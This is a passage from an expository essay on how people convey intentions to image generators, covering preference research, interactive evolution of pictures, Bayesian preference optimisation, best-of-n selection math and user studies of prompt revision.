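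Whether the preference doesn't exist yet or exists but hasn't been discovered, the person can't state it in a prompt written at the start. The two readings differ over whether a perfect language would help, and over whether a later choice can be mistaken. If Plott is right, the parent may have stopped at the ninth picture too soon. If Slovic is right about this case, the parent didn't miss a better picture, at least judged by what they wanted beforehand.

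Both are also compatible with people having firm preferences. The bets were nearly equal in value, so the students had little reason to care which they took. If one bet had offered $4 and the other $400 at the same odds, no way of asking would have produced a reversal. A parent who can't choose between two funny cats may still be certain that they don't want a dog.

### What people can find in a mental image

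People can also have a definite picture in mind and still not know how they will react to it. Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg tested something close to this in *Can Mental Images Be Ambiguous?* (1985), using a drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Fifteen participants practised on other ambiguous figures so that they knew how a picture could switch. They then saw the duck-rabbit briefly and formed a mental image of it. None could find a second animal in the image when asked. They then drew what they had been imagining, and all fifteen found the second animal in their own drawings.

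The participants drew from their mental images, so those images must have contained the shape in enough detail. Apparently, they couldn't reinterpret it in their heads. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image comes with an interpretation, so a person who imagines the shape as a duck can discover the rabbit only after drawing it.

Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah disagreed, and in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (1989) they had people build mental images from instructions. For example, they asked people to imagine a capital B, turn it 90 degrees to the left, put a downward-pointing triangle of the same width beneath it, and remove the horizontal line. The result is a heart, which people often saw in their heads without having guessed it in advance. Mary Peterson, John Kihlstrom and colleagues then reported in *Mental Images Can Be Ambiguous* (1992)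 that, with suitable hints, people could find the second animal even in a mental image of the duck-rabbit.

So people can discover something new in a mental image. The narrower conclusion that has held up better is that people can combine parts in the head fairly well, but restructuring a figure is much easier with a sketch. Ilse Verstijnen, Cees van Leeuwen and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Sketching and Creative Discovery* (1998). The heart comes from combining simple parts, while finding the rabbit means taking apart a figure that already looks like something.

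These experiments tested what people could see in a shape, not whether they liked it. They bear on prompts because a complete and accurate description can still leave out something its author would have cared about. Suppose the parent with the grey, one-eyed cat asks for exactly that cat in a pirate's eyepatch. The picture matches the request in every detail, but the parent notices only on seeing it that the patch covers the missing eye, so it could be any grey cat. Before writing the prompt, the parent already wanted a recognisable portrait and had thought of the eyepatch, but hadn't realised that the two conflicted.

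When people say they don't know what they want, they may often have a preference but not have worked out its consequences. Turing thought people similarly fail to work out the consequences of facts. A few more minutes' thought might reveal the problem with the eyepatch, but a perfect language wouldn't.

### People who do know

The economist David Galenson argued in *Old Masters and Young Geniuses* (2006) that important artists fall roughly into two kinds. Experimental artists have imprecise goals, proceed by trial and error, and rarely feel that they have finished. Conceptual artists know what they want to convey, plan the work, and carry it out. Galenson used auction prices to estimate the age at which painters produced their most valuable work. Cézanne, his leading experimental artist, peaked at 67, the age at which he died, while Picasso, his leading conceptual artist, peaked at 26.

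Cézanne seems to have worked out what he wanted as he painted. The dealer Ambroise Vollard recalled sitting for him 115 times, after which Cézanne abandoned the portrait and remarked that he was not displeased with the shirt front. Sol LeWitt, at the other extreme, wrote in 1967 that a conceptual artist makes all the decisions beforehand, so carrying them out is perfunctory. His wall drawings show that some artists can fully decide what they want before anyone makes a mark.

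Picasso made hundreds of studies for *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, which he painted in 1907, his peak year. Early versions included a sailor and a medical student, whom he later removed. He had largely made up his mind by the time he painted the canvas, but he had made it up by drawing versions and looking at them. A full plan can therefore come from the process Schön described. Prices can't show how an artist worked, so Galenson had to rely on letters, sketches and recollections to decide which type each artist was.

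Some artists work in both ways, so the difference depends on the task as much as on the person. Henry Moore, the English sculptor, wrote in 1937 that he sometimes began a drawing with no problem to solve, only a desire to use pencil on paper, and drew until an idea crystallised. At other times he began with a set subject, or with a sculptural problem to solve in a block of stone of known dimensions.

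Commissions are often exact from the start. Collingwood imagined a sculptor making a Madonna and child, three feet high, in Hoptonwood stone, to fill a vacant niche over a church door. Real contracts could be as precise. In 1485 Domenico Ghirlandaio agreed to paint an *Adoration of the Magi* for a foundling hospital in Florence, and the contract required the blue to be ultramarine worth about four florins an ounce. It referred to a drawing for the composition and left particulars to the judgement of the friar who had written the contract. The hospital knew the subject, materials, price and layout it wanted, and the friar, as its representative, could decide the rest when there was something to look at.

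Many people also know the result they want and lack only the skill to produce it. Someone may hear a tune in their head but be unable to play it, or want a picture of a grandmother's kitchen that nobody ever photographed. If the picture puts the stove on the wrong side, they can say so at once. People like this would benefit most from a better language or a sketch, because their intent is clear but not fully expressed.

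### Tasks where the aim comes late

Step 1 is false for tasks that reproduce something, such as the grandmother's kitchen, and for tasks that carry out a finished plan. It is also mostly false for the parts of a work that serve a practical purpose. A person who needs a diagram of a bicycle pump knows what it has to explain, although they may have no view about the colour of the handle.

The idea that people don't know what they want until they see it is most plausible for open invention, such as a new character, the look of an imaginary city, or an essay whose author is still working out what they think. Even then, people usually know part of what they want. The Patchwork users who had no developed world in mind presumably knew that they wanted to tell a story, and perhaps that it should be funny. At the start, people tend to lack the particulars, and above all the qualities that depend on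 how the particulars combine. Sibley's point that a slight change can ruin a delicate picture helps explain why. Someone can want a vase to be delicate from the beginning and have no preference between two curves until they see each one beside the rest of the vase.

The words "however long" in step 3 also need care, because people can form an aim while they write a prompt. Collingwood's poet discovered what he felt by finding words for it, and a novelist who writes three pages of notes on a narrator may realize by the second page that the narrator is lying. A prompt written this way contains an aim that its author did not have when they started typing. This happens most easily in prose, where the notes are made of words, like the finished work, and can turn into a draft. An illustrator can decide in notes what happened to the woman in the portrait, but is less likely to decide there how far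 her eyelid should drop.

Experience also helps people foresee results. An orchestral composer can often tell from the score how a chord will sound, while a beginner has to hear it. But even skilled people don't always know what they want in advance. Cézanne, for example, had been painting for about forty years when Vollard sat for him.

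## How choosing among variations conveys an intention

A parent who can't describe the cat pirate they want, or who has no picture in mind yet, can still look at four pictures and say which they like best. Choices like this can steer a model. The system shows several variations, the person picks one, and the system generates new variations that resemble it. This repeats until the person is satisfied or gives up.

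Choosing a picture affects the next set only if the new variations resemble it. Suppose the parent chooses a grey cat over an orange, a black and a white one. If the system then draws four more pictures from the same two-word prompt with new random seeds, all four cats may be orange. If it keeps the cat grey and varies other features, the parent can then choose the eye, the hat and the expression.

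### The arithmetic of a choice

A choice among four equally likely options carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Ten such choices carry 20 bits, enough to single out one of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, and the parent looks at only forty pictures to make them.

This best case requires each round to split the remaining possibilities into four equal groups, with one picture representing each group, and the parent to pick the picture whose group contains the one they want. In the first round, each picture represents 262,144 possibilities. This works if the groups differ in fur colour, because one grey cat is representative of the grey cats, but it works badly if they differ in a way that a single picture doesn't reveal.

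Independent random draws are far slower than selection. If each draw has one chance in 1,048,576 of producing the right picture, it takes 1,048,576 draws on average, or about twelve days nonstop at one picture a second. Ten ideal rounds of selection would supply the 20 or so bits that "cat pirate" leaves out of the parent's picture of a grey, one-eyed cat, without the parent adding a word.

Real choices among four pictures usually carry less than 2 bits. If the system already gave the parent a 70% chance of picking the first picture and a 10% chance of picking each of the others, the choice would carry 1.36 bits on average. If three of the four cats have mangled paws, nearly everyone will pick the fourth, so the choice conveys almost nothing about this particular parent.

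### Keeping the best of several

Many people type a prompt, get four pictures and keep the best one, without generating further variations from it. Engineers do the same with language models, usually with an automatic scorer in place of the person, and call it best-of-*n* sampling. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) studies how far this moves the output from what the model would have produced without the selection.

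Let p(*x*) be the model's probability of producing *x*, and pₙ(*x*) the probability that *x* is the best of *n* independent draws. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(pₙ(*x*)/p(*x*)) over the outputs that selection yields. Beirami and colleagues prove that

D(pₙ ‖ p) ≤ log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The logarithm is natural, so for *n* = 4 the limit is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636, or about 0.92 bits.

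To see why this is less than 2 bits, suppose the parent has ranked every picture the model could make, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. If the parent's choice always came from the best quarter, those pictures would become four times as likely as before, a shift of exactly 2 bits. But the best of four draws lands in that quarter only 1 − (¾)⁴ = 68% of the time, because sometimes all four fall below it. In general, the best of *n* draws has rank *u* with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula.

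The click can still carry 2 bits, but only to someone who knows which three pictures the parent rejected. Someone who sees only the chosen picture learns less about the parent's taste. A system that generates the next round has access to the rejected pictures, so it can use all the information in the click.

Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper limit, using the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. Suppose the cat faces left or right, and the parent wants it to face left. Getting a left-facing cat every time would be a shift of 1 bit, so no number of tries can produce a larger shift, although the formula's value grows without bound as tries are added. With four tries, the shift is 0.66 bits. The formula is nearly exact when each single output is very improbable, as a detailed picture is. *Information Theoretic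 Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper limit in a different way.

The limit also rises slowly with the number of pictures. Someone who picks the best of forty pictures from one prompt shifts the output by at most 3.9 bits, and picking from a thousand raises that maximum only to 8.5 bits. If the person instead sees forty pictures in ten rounds of four, with each round building on the previous one, their choices can convey up to 20 bits.

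### Breeding pictures

People were selecting images this way decades before image generators accepted text prompts. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that drew branching stick figures, called biomorphs, from a short list of numbers that served as genes. The user chose a figure, the program drew offspring with slightly altered genes, and the user chose again. Researchers call this interactive evolution.

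Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, applied the method to plants, textures and animations. His plants grew from 21 numbers that controlled traits such as how often a stem branched. To make a new plant, the program copied the parent's numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and randomly changed some of them. With the settings Sims found useful, each number had a 20% chance of changing by up to 0.4, so a typical offspring differed from its parent in about four numbers. The user saw 20 to 40 offspring at a time and kept one or two. The user could also mate a plant that had good leaves with one that had a good trunk, and each offspring took some numbers from each parent.

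The user only had to look at the plants and choose among them, without knowing what any of the numbers did. Adjusting 21 sliders by hand would have required the user to predict how the settings interact.

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, let people continue breeding each other's pictures. A small network of mathematical functions drew each picture by computing a colour for every position (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). The networks started out simple and gained parts as they mutated. In each round, users saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next 15. They could publish a result for anyone to use as a new starting point. By August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 published pictures, including faces, fish and landscapes.

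Branching was a response to user fatigue. Secretan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one person usually lasts 10 to 20 rounds. The average published picture took about 20 rounds in its final session and 151 in total, including the rounds that produced its ancestors. Picking one picture out of 15 carries up to 3.9 bits, so 151 picks could carry up to about 590 bits, more than the 165 to 358 bits in a fifty-word prompt.

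Those bits came from more than one person, though. Someone who spent 14 rounds turning a stranger's landscape into a different one contributed only those choices, and the shoreline and skyline came from the stranger. A picture's total number of rounds was also barely correlated with its average rating (0.088). Picbreeder therefore shows that selection can accumulate a great deal of information, but not that the information expresses any one user's intention.

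### Choosing what to show next

Interactive evolution picks the user's next options at random, so many of them waste the user's attention. A program can do better by estimating what the user likes and choosing the next options accordingly.

Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, described such a method in 2007 for artists who have to set the numbers that control how a simulated material reflects light. The artist sees two renderings and picks one. The program assumes that some unknown function *f* gives the artist's liking for every possible setting, and that similar settings get similar values. From the choices so far, it estimates *f* everywhere, along with how uncertain each estimate is. It then looks for the setting *x* with the greatest expected improvement,

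EI(*x*) = E[max(0, *f*(*x*) − *f*(best so far))],

and shows a rendering of it in the next comparison. A setting can score well because the program expects the artist to like it or because the program knows little about that region, so the search alternates between refining a favourite and trying something new. This approach is called preferential Bayesian optimisation. González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, found that the way a program models the relations between options is the key to cutting the number of comparisons. One choice of a dull bronze over a shiny one can then count as evidence about many other dull surfaces.

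Brochu and colleagues asked for comparisons because people use rating scales inconsistently. An artist may rate a surface seven out of ten at first and five after seeing better ones, but can still say which of two surfaces is better. In tests with simulated users, the method found good settings when there were two or four numbers to adjust. With six, it did poorly even after 50 comparisons, and the researchers thought asking a real user for more would be unacceptable.

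Offering more options at once can help users get further with the same effort. Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020), in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, tested this on photo colour correction with 12 sliders. Their program takes a flat slice through the 12-dimensional space of settings, with the current favourite at the centre and the setting with the greatest expected improvement at one corner. It displays the slice as a grid of 25 versions of the photograph. The user clicks on the best one, and the grid zooms in around it. After four clicks, the program takes a new slice.

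Six people tried the gallery on two photographs each. They were satisfied after 5.36 slices on average, at about 15 seconds per slice, so the process took less than a minute and a half. The study shows that beginners can use the method, but not how much it helps them, because participants had no particular result to match and Koyama and colleagues did not compare the gallery with ordinary sliders.

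In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) imagine a user, Alice, who wants a picture of the street where she grew up. She rewrites her prompt until new wording no longer brings the picture closer, but she can still tell when one picture is closer than another. Their system, MultiBO, then shows her several variations and lets her choose one or more. Current image generators have no short list of sliders to adjust, so MultiBO creates the variations by warping some of the model's internal features partway through the removal of noise, using a small set of numbers that the optimiser can search. The researchers prefer several options to a pair because *K* options divide the possibilities into *K* parts instead of two. They assume that a user will answer about 50 questions.

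### Asking the most useful question

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a person's choices to write a better prompt. In the paper's example, a hiker types "an app icon for hiking". The system displays a question about what the main visual element should be, along with icons showing a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. The hiker clicks on the mountain, and the system adds "mountain" to a visible list of requirements before displaying a question about something else. At the end, a language model turns the list into a prompt.

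To decide what to ask, the language model first proposes features that might matter, such as the colour scheme. It then imagines many complete icons that the hiker might want, all consistent with the answers so far. For each possible question *q*, the system computes a score:

score(*q*) = α · H, with H = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*.

Here *pᵢ* is the estimated probability that the hiker will choose option *i*, and α is the estimated effect of the feature on how well the final image matches the hiker's wishes. H is the entropy of the answer, which is the expected information gained from it. The best question is one whose answer is hard to predict and has a large effect on how well the image matches those wishes.

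Suppose the model generates twenty possible icons, five with each of the four main elements. A question about the main element then has an entropy of 2 bits. If only two of the twenty have lettering, a question about lettering has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the question about the main element would come first unless lettering had a much larger α. A question about the colour of the bootlaces would score low, even if the colour is very hard to predict, because it has so little effect on the icon.

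The pictures in each question share a seed and all other settings, so that they differ as little as possible apart from the feature being asked about. If the hiker chose a mountain over a boot and the mountain picture also had a nicer sky, it would be unclear whether the hiker chose it for the mountain or the sky. The hiker can type an answer under "Other" when none of the pictures fits.

In a user study, participants felt that the results matched their intentions better than those from prompts they wrote themselves. The method suits people who can recognize what they want but can't think of the word for it. It is less suited to qualities that have no word, because every click becomes a phrase in a prompt. The illustrator who wants a face that looks slightly less confident might pick the right portrait, but the system might record that choice only as "expression: hesitant". MultiBO avoids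 this loss by storing the choice as numbers, but nobody can read or correct those numbers.

The score also depends on what the language model generates as plausible. If all twenty of the cat pirates it generates have two eyes under the eyepatch, the question of how many eyes the cat has scores zero, and the system won't ask it. The parent of the one-eyed cat would have to specify the single eye without being asked.

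### When a found image becomes the target

One of the best-known pictures on Picbreeder is a skull that took 74 rounds to evolve. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) asked whether the same software could find it again on purpose. They chose six pictures as targets, including the skull, and replaced the human user with an automatic score for how closely each candidate matched the target, based on the brightness of each pixel and the differences between neighbouring pixels. They made 20 runs for each target, with 150 candidates per round instead of 15 and up to 30,000 rounds per run.

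| Target | Rounds originally | Successful runs out of 20 | Average rounds when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The original skull had taken about 1,100 candidate pictures. Each failed run went through 4.5 million.

Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that the ancestors of a picture often look nothing like it. The skull descended from pictures that resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People had kept these because they were appealing, but a search that scored pictures by their resemblance to a skull would have discarded them, and would have done so sooner if the score were more accurate. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue more generally that rewarding closeness to a goal can prevent a search from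 reaching it. In a maze, for instance, the path to the exit may first lead away from it, so someone who always steps toward the exit gets stuck against a wall.

Part of the contrast comes from how the targets were chosen. Nobody on Picbreeder had set out to make that skull. The site's users found thousands of pictures, and the researchers later picked some of them as targets. Finding something good is much easier than finding one particular thing, just as a lottery is more likely to have a winner than any given person is to win it. Woolley and Stanley similarly say that Picbreeder's real achievement may be that it keeps producing interesting pictures, rather than that it produced any one of them.

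A person would also judge the images better than the automatic score did. Someone hoping for a skull might notice that a symmetrical dish with two dark spots could become one, even though its pixels match badly. Still, Woolley and Stanley report that people who come to Picbreeder with a particular aim often find it frustrating, and consider it virtually impossible for anyone to evolve the skull again from scratch.

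People with a fixed aim can therefore make a mistake by picking the closest picture every time. Suppose the parent wants a picture of the family's grey cat with its lopsided stance. One picture has the right stance but orange fur, and another has grey fur but an ordinary stance. The grey one looks more like the family cat overall, so the parent picks it. That choice loses the stance, which is hard to describe, and keeps the colour, which the parent could have requested with one word.

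Prompts make the problem much smaller than it was on Picbreeder. Its users started from simple abstract patterns, while someone who wants a skull today can type "skull" and start from a good one. Once an image is near the goal, closeness is usually a better guide, because a small change in the right direction tends to look like an improvement. MultiBO relies on this by having Alice choose the pictures closest to her street only after she has taken the prompt as far as she can. The problem matters less to people with an open aim, since they can develop whatever interests them, such as the doughnut.

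### How selection fails

Choosing among variations can't produce a picture that the model can't make. Sims noted that a fixed set of numbers puts "solid boundaries" on the possible results. The 21 numbers that described his plants could produce endless trees but no new rule of growth, so for his textures he switched to formulas that could grow longer as they mutated. With an image generator, the boundary is often a matter of degree. If the model draws exactly four chairs in one kitchen out of twenty, a person who looks at sixty kitchens has a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is right. If it never draws four, every kitchen the person can choose will be wrong. A system that searches near the current picture may also be unable to reach a result that the model could make from a different prompt.

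Selection also fails when the options don't differ in ways that matter. If four pictures of a cat differ only in the clouds behind it, the parent can express a preference only about the clouds. This is common because many models produce outputs with little variety. Larger changes don't always help, because changing everything discards what the parent had already chosen. Sims observed that large random changes are less likely to be improvements, although a search sometimes needs them to find something new.

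A choice also conveys less information when people choose inconsistently. In the model that Brochu and colleagues use, the probability that someone picks the option they really prefer depends on how much more they like it, relative to the random variation in their judgement. If the difference in liking equals the typical size of that variation, they pick the better of two options 76% of the time, and the choice conveys about 0.2 bits instead of 1. The options become more alike as a search narrows, so the last details take the most choices to settle.

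If each choice permanently rules out the rest, a single mistake can eliminate what the person wants. Someone who picks the right group 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of making no errors in ten rounds. Bayesian methods tolerate mistakes better because they treat each choice as evidence, which later choices can outweigh. But they usually assume that the person's taste stays the same. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, and one of their six participants reported choosing by "criteria that I didn't have at the beginning". They suggest letting users discard their earlier choices. When someone's intent is still unformed, those choices may express preferences they no longer hold.

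A group's choices can be inconsistent even if each person's are consistent. Secretan and colleagues describe the Living Image Project, a website where visitors voted on which pictures should reproduce. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had completed only 25 rounds, and the voters' inability to coordinate made it hard to evolve anything recognisable.

Finally, tiredness limits how much people can convey. Someone who gives up after 20 rounds of choosing among four pictures has conveyed at most 40 bits, and usually far fewer. Koyama and colleagues warn that Bayesian optimisation performs poorly with more than about 20 numbers to adjust, while a character's face in an animated film often has around 50. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *PromptMap* that users of image generators may find nothing useful after many hours and hundreds of images. They watched six frequent users, four of them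 professional artists, and found that people lost track of what they had tried, repeated old attempts and forgot promising ones. Their tool displays the history as a branching tree, so that a user whose recent attempts aren't working can find where they went wrong.

People tire sooner when they can't take in the options at a glance. Koyama and colleagues expect their gallery to work badly for designing synthesiser sounds, because a person has to listen to the options one after another. Stories also have to be read one at a time. Four pictures take a few seconds to compare, but four 1,500-word stories take about 25 minutes to read, so ten rounds would take more than four hours. A novelist could get through many more rounds by choosing among four versions of one sentence, but would then be choosing its wording rather than the shape of the story.

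## Experiments on whether repeated attempts reach the intended result

Most people who use an image generator type a prompt, look at the result, change the wording and try again. To test whether this gets them what they intended, an experimenter has to know what that was.

In a known-target task, the experimenter shows participants a picture to reproduce. Participants don't have to work out what they want, and a computer can measure how closely their images match it. In an open task, participants pursue their own ideas. This is closer to ordinary use, but only the participants can judge whether an image matches what they had in mind, so the experimenter has to rely on their reports.

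Copying a picture is a stricter task than most real requests. A parent who wants a grey, one-eyed cat pirate may not care about the ship behind it, but someone copying the picture has to reproduce the ship too. Copying is easier in that the target stays on the screen, while an idea in someone's head may be vague or change.

### Copying a picture with words

*ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2024) describes an online game that ran from March to May 2023. Players saw a target image, typed a prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, and got back a picture with a score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the target. They made 51,026 attempts at 191 targets, and a player usually tried each target about nine times. The average score rose from 51.9 on the first attempt to 70.3 on the last, but the researchers count only scores above 80 as adequate.

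Players could stop whenever they liked, which makes the last score hard to interpret. Someone who quits as soon as a good picture appears will end on a high score, even if the picture came about by luck. The researchers had also helped players by trying 50 seeds with the target's own caption or prompt and fixing the seed whose picture came closest to the target.

In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2025) asked twenty university students to copy ten pictures each, with the number of attempts fixed in advance at ten per picture. Stable Diffusion 3 had generated the pictures, and the students used the same model, seed and settings, so each picture's original prompt would have reproduced it exactly.

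The table shows how much lower each attempt scored than the tenth on automatic measures of similarity, and how often, in 150 rankings, students ranked that attempt as the closest of their ten.

| Attempt | Similarity relative to the tenth | Times ranked closest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.053 | 12 |
| 2 | −0.046 | 9 |
| 3 | −0.032 | 9 |
| 4 | −0.025 | 7 |
| 5 | −0.025 | 10 |
| 6 | −0.023 | 11 |
| 7 | −0.018 | 13 |
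| 8 | −0.007 | 14 |
| 9 | −0.001 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 | 44 |

The baseline estimate for the tenth attempt was 0.620. If 1 means a perfect match, the students had closed about 12% of the gap left by their first attempt.

Trinh and colleagues say that improvement levelled off at about the seventh attempt, because scores from then on did not differ significantly from those on the tenth. That test can't show very precisely when improvement levelled off. The estimates hardly change between the fourth and sixth attempts, rise by another 0.016 by the eighth, and then stay almost flat.

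The original prompt would have reproduced the target image, so the model's limits don't explain the remaining gap. The students didn't find that prompt, or another that worked as well, even though they had the target in front of them. Some of the original prompts may have contained style terms that nobody could guess from the picture, but the result is still fairly direct evidence that people lose something when they put a picture into words.

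For half of the targets, students also saw a similarity score after each attempt, which made no significant difference. People can tell from a score that a picture is still wrong, but not which words to change.

### How much the model adds and how much the wording adds

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, ran a much larger copying experiment in December 2023. The 1,893 people in the final sample each tried to reproduce one of 15 images, such as a stock photograph or a picture of a building. Participants had 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was among the closest 20%.

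The researchers randomly gave each person one of two OpenAI image models, DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which. A third group also used DALL-E 3, but a language model, GPT-4, rewrote their prompts without showing them the changes.

The researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt to limit the effect of a single lucky result on its score. They converted each picture and the target into embeddings and measured how closely these matched, with 1 as the maximum. DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2 users, or about 0.19 standard deviations.

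Both groups improved slowly with repeated attempts. Similarity rose by about 0.0011 per attempt with DALL-E 2 and 0.0021 with DALL-E 3, or roughly 0.010 and 0.019 from the first attempt to the tenth. The larger gain is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a typical person's progress was small compared with the differences among the pictures.

Jahani and colleagues then ran each group's prompts through the other group's model. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3, a gain almost as large as that from eight further attempts on DALL-E 2. This gain accounts for 51% of the difference between the two groups, and changes in the prompts account for the other 49%. People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably not padding. The researchers found no reliable improvement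 when they gave those prompts to DALL-E 2, so longer descriptions helped only with a model that could follow them.

Participants didn't know which model they had, so the two groups had no reason to write differently until they saw their first results. The 49% is therefore evidence that people learn from the pictures they get. But it is a share of the difference between the two models, not of the distance to the target. It is also imprecise, since the prompts' share was 45% or 56% with other ways of scoring.

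Weaker performers gained more from the better model than strong ones did, while the benefit from changed prompts didn't vary measurably with performance. People who often used generative AI tended to do somewhat worse than those who rarely did, as did frequent programmers, but the reason isn't clear from the study.

Automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage. The rewriter often added details that weren't in the target or slightly changed what the person had meant. The true loss may be larger, because the researchers couldn't switch the rewriter off for the comparison group. They could only instruct it to leave prompts alone, and it still altered 59% of them, though usually less.

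On the *GenOlympiad* benchmark, by contrast, rewriting more than doubled one image model's score. The two results are compatible because a benchmark prompt contains every requirement the picture has to meet, so a rewriter can make it clearer without knowing anything else. In the copying experiment, only the participant could see the target, so any detail the rewriter added was a guess. A rewriter would likewise be guessing if a parent pictured a particular cat with a missing eye but didn't mention the eye.

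Jahani and colleagues also give a simple mathematical account of why people adapt their prompts. Let θ be the model's ability to turn words into the right picture, *s* the person's skill, and *x* the effort they put into prompting, which costs them *k* per unit. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − exp(−θ*sx*),

so each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. Someone who weighs quality against cost will choose the effort *x*\* and reach the quality Q\*:

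*x*\* = ln(θ*s*/*k*) / (θ*s*), Q\* = 1 − *k*/(θ*s*).

According to the paper, effort rises as the model improves, but by this formula that is true only while θ*s*/*k* is below *e*, or about 2.72 (Q\* below 63%). Beyond that point, people put in less effort as the model improves, because they need less to get a good enough picture. The longer prompts of DALL-E 3 users fit the range where effort rises, but users of a much better model might write shorter ones.

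The 51% and 49% therefore describe one upgrade in 2023 and are a poor guide to the image models of 2026. Newer models follow long prompts far more closely, though not perfectly. Better models are less likely to remove the difficulty that Trinh and colleagues' students had, because the model the students used could already make the target.

### Bad edits and lucky pictures

Revising a prompt often makes the picture worse. In the ArtWhisperer game, 48.6% of changes raised the score, about 10% made almost no difference, and about 41% lowered it. Players mostly made small changes, even when their first prompt had scored badly. Players who reached high scores described the same picture in quite different ways, so they weren't converging on one correct wording.

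In Jahani and colleagues' experiment, the more successful participants tended to keep their prompts similar from one attempt to the next. After a poor picture, a moderate change to the prompt worked better than a very small one, and a complete rewrite brought no further benefit. Small changes worked best after a good picture.

People could easily misjudge which of these situations they were in, because each attempt used a new random draw and they couldn't tell luck from a good prompt. Someone whose prompt usually gives a fine grey cat may see one bad cat and throw the prompt away. The researchers generated extra pictures from every prompt to tell whether a participant had seen an unusually good or bad example. After a lucky picture, people kept more of their wording, wrote slightly longer prompts and did better on the next attempt than people who had been unlucky. The effect seems to have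 been brief, as luck on the first attempt had no clear influence on how people did overall.

Chance also affects which attempt is worth keeping. Trinh and colleagues' students ranked their tenth picture closest to the target in 44 of 150 cases, more than the 15 expected if all attempts had been equally good. In the other 106 cases, an earlier picture was closest, including 12 where it was the first. People who always keep their latest picture will therefore often discard a better one. The students may also have favoured their final pictures because they expected to improve, in which case an earlier picture was closest even more often than the rankings show.

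### One method with a known target and an open task

Wen and colleagues used both kinds of task to test adaptive prompt elicitation, their system that asks questions illustrated with pictures and turns the answers into a prompt. In the tasks with known targets, a language model stood in for the user. The language model could see the target picture in 30 everyday image requests from the DesignBench benchmark. In 29 professional design tasks from IDEA-Bench, it had a full written description instead, and the researchers compared the results with pictures generated from that description.

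After up to 15 rounds, similarity to the target rose from 0.639 to 0.654 on DesignBench and from 0.554 to 0.621 on IDEA-Bench. A perfect match scores 1, so the system closed about 4% of the gap on DesignBench and 15% on IDEA-Bench. These percentages understate how much of the achievable improvement the system delivered, because a perfect score was out of reach in practice: even an ideal prompt gives a different picture with a different seed.

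A simpler version, which asked questions without calculating which would be most informative, reached 0.636 and 0.611. Most of the gain on IDEA-Bench therefore came from simply asking questions. Automatically rewriting the first prompt without asking questions gained almost nothing on either benchmark by this measure. The results also varied by task. Similarity rose from 0.576 to 0.707 for interior design, where a short request leaves dozens of furnishings unspecified, but only from 0.586 to 0.598 for architectural style.

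For the open task, Wen and colleagues recruited 128 people online. Each received a general assignment, such as designing a logo or a dream interior, and decided for themselves what to make. Half answered the system's questions, and half wrote and revised their own prompts. Everyone had up to 15 minutes. They then rated four aspects of the experience from 1 to 7. Three of these correspond to the capability, instruction and intentionality gaps that make up the gulf of envisioning.

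| Rating | Own prompts | System's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4.45 | 5.48 |
| Instruction | 5.09 | 5.85 |
| Intentionality | 3.88 | 4.91 |
| Overall help with envisioning | 4.81 | 5.59 |
| Sum, out of 28 | 18.23 | 21.84 |

The 3.61-point difference is 37% of the gap between the maximum score and the score of the group that wrote its own prompts. People rated statements about how well the system supported them, so a high sum doesn't necessarily mean that the final picture matched their idea. Wen and colleagues nevertheless call the sum a measure of alignment with the user's intention.

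People who answered questions needed 4.88 image generations on average to get a satisfactory result, compared with 8.06 for those who did not. This difference overstates how quick the method was, because the 64 people in the question group also answered 676 questions, more than ten each, most of which came with their own pictures. They went through more rounds in total, but each round was easier than rewriting a prompt, and the two groups reported about the same workload. Participants rated 53% of the questions as useful.

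The questions may have helped beginners most, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Among people who wrote their own prompts, those who used image generators at least weekly gave an average total of 19.73, compared with 17.56 for less frequent users. With the questions, the two averages were almost identical, at 21.80 and 21.86.

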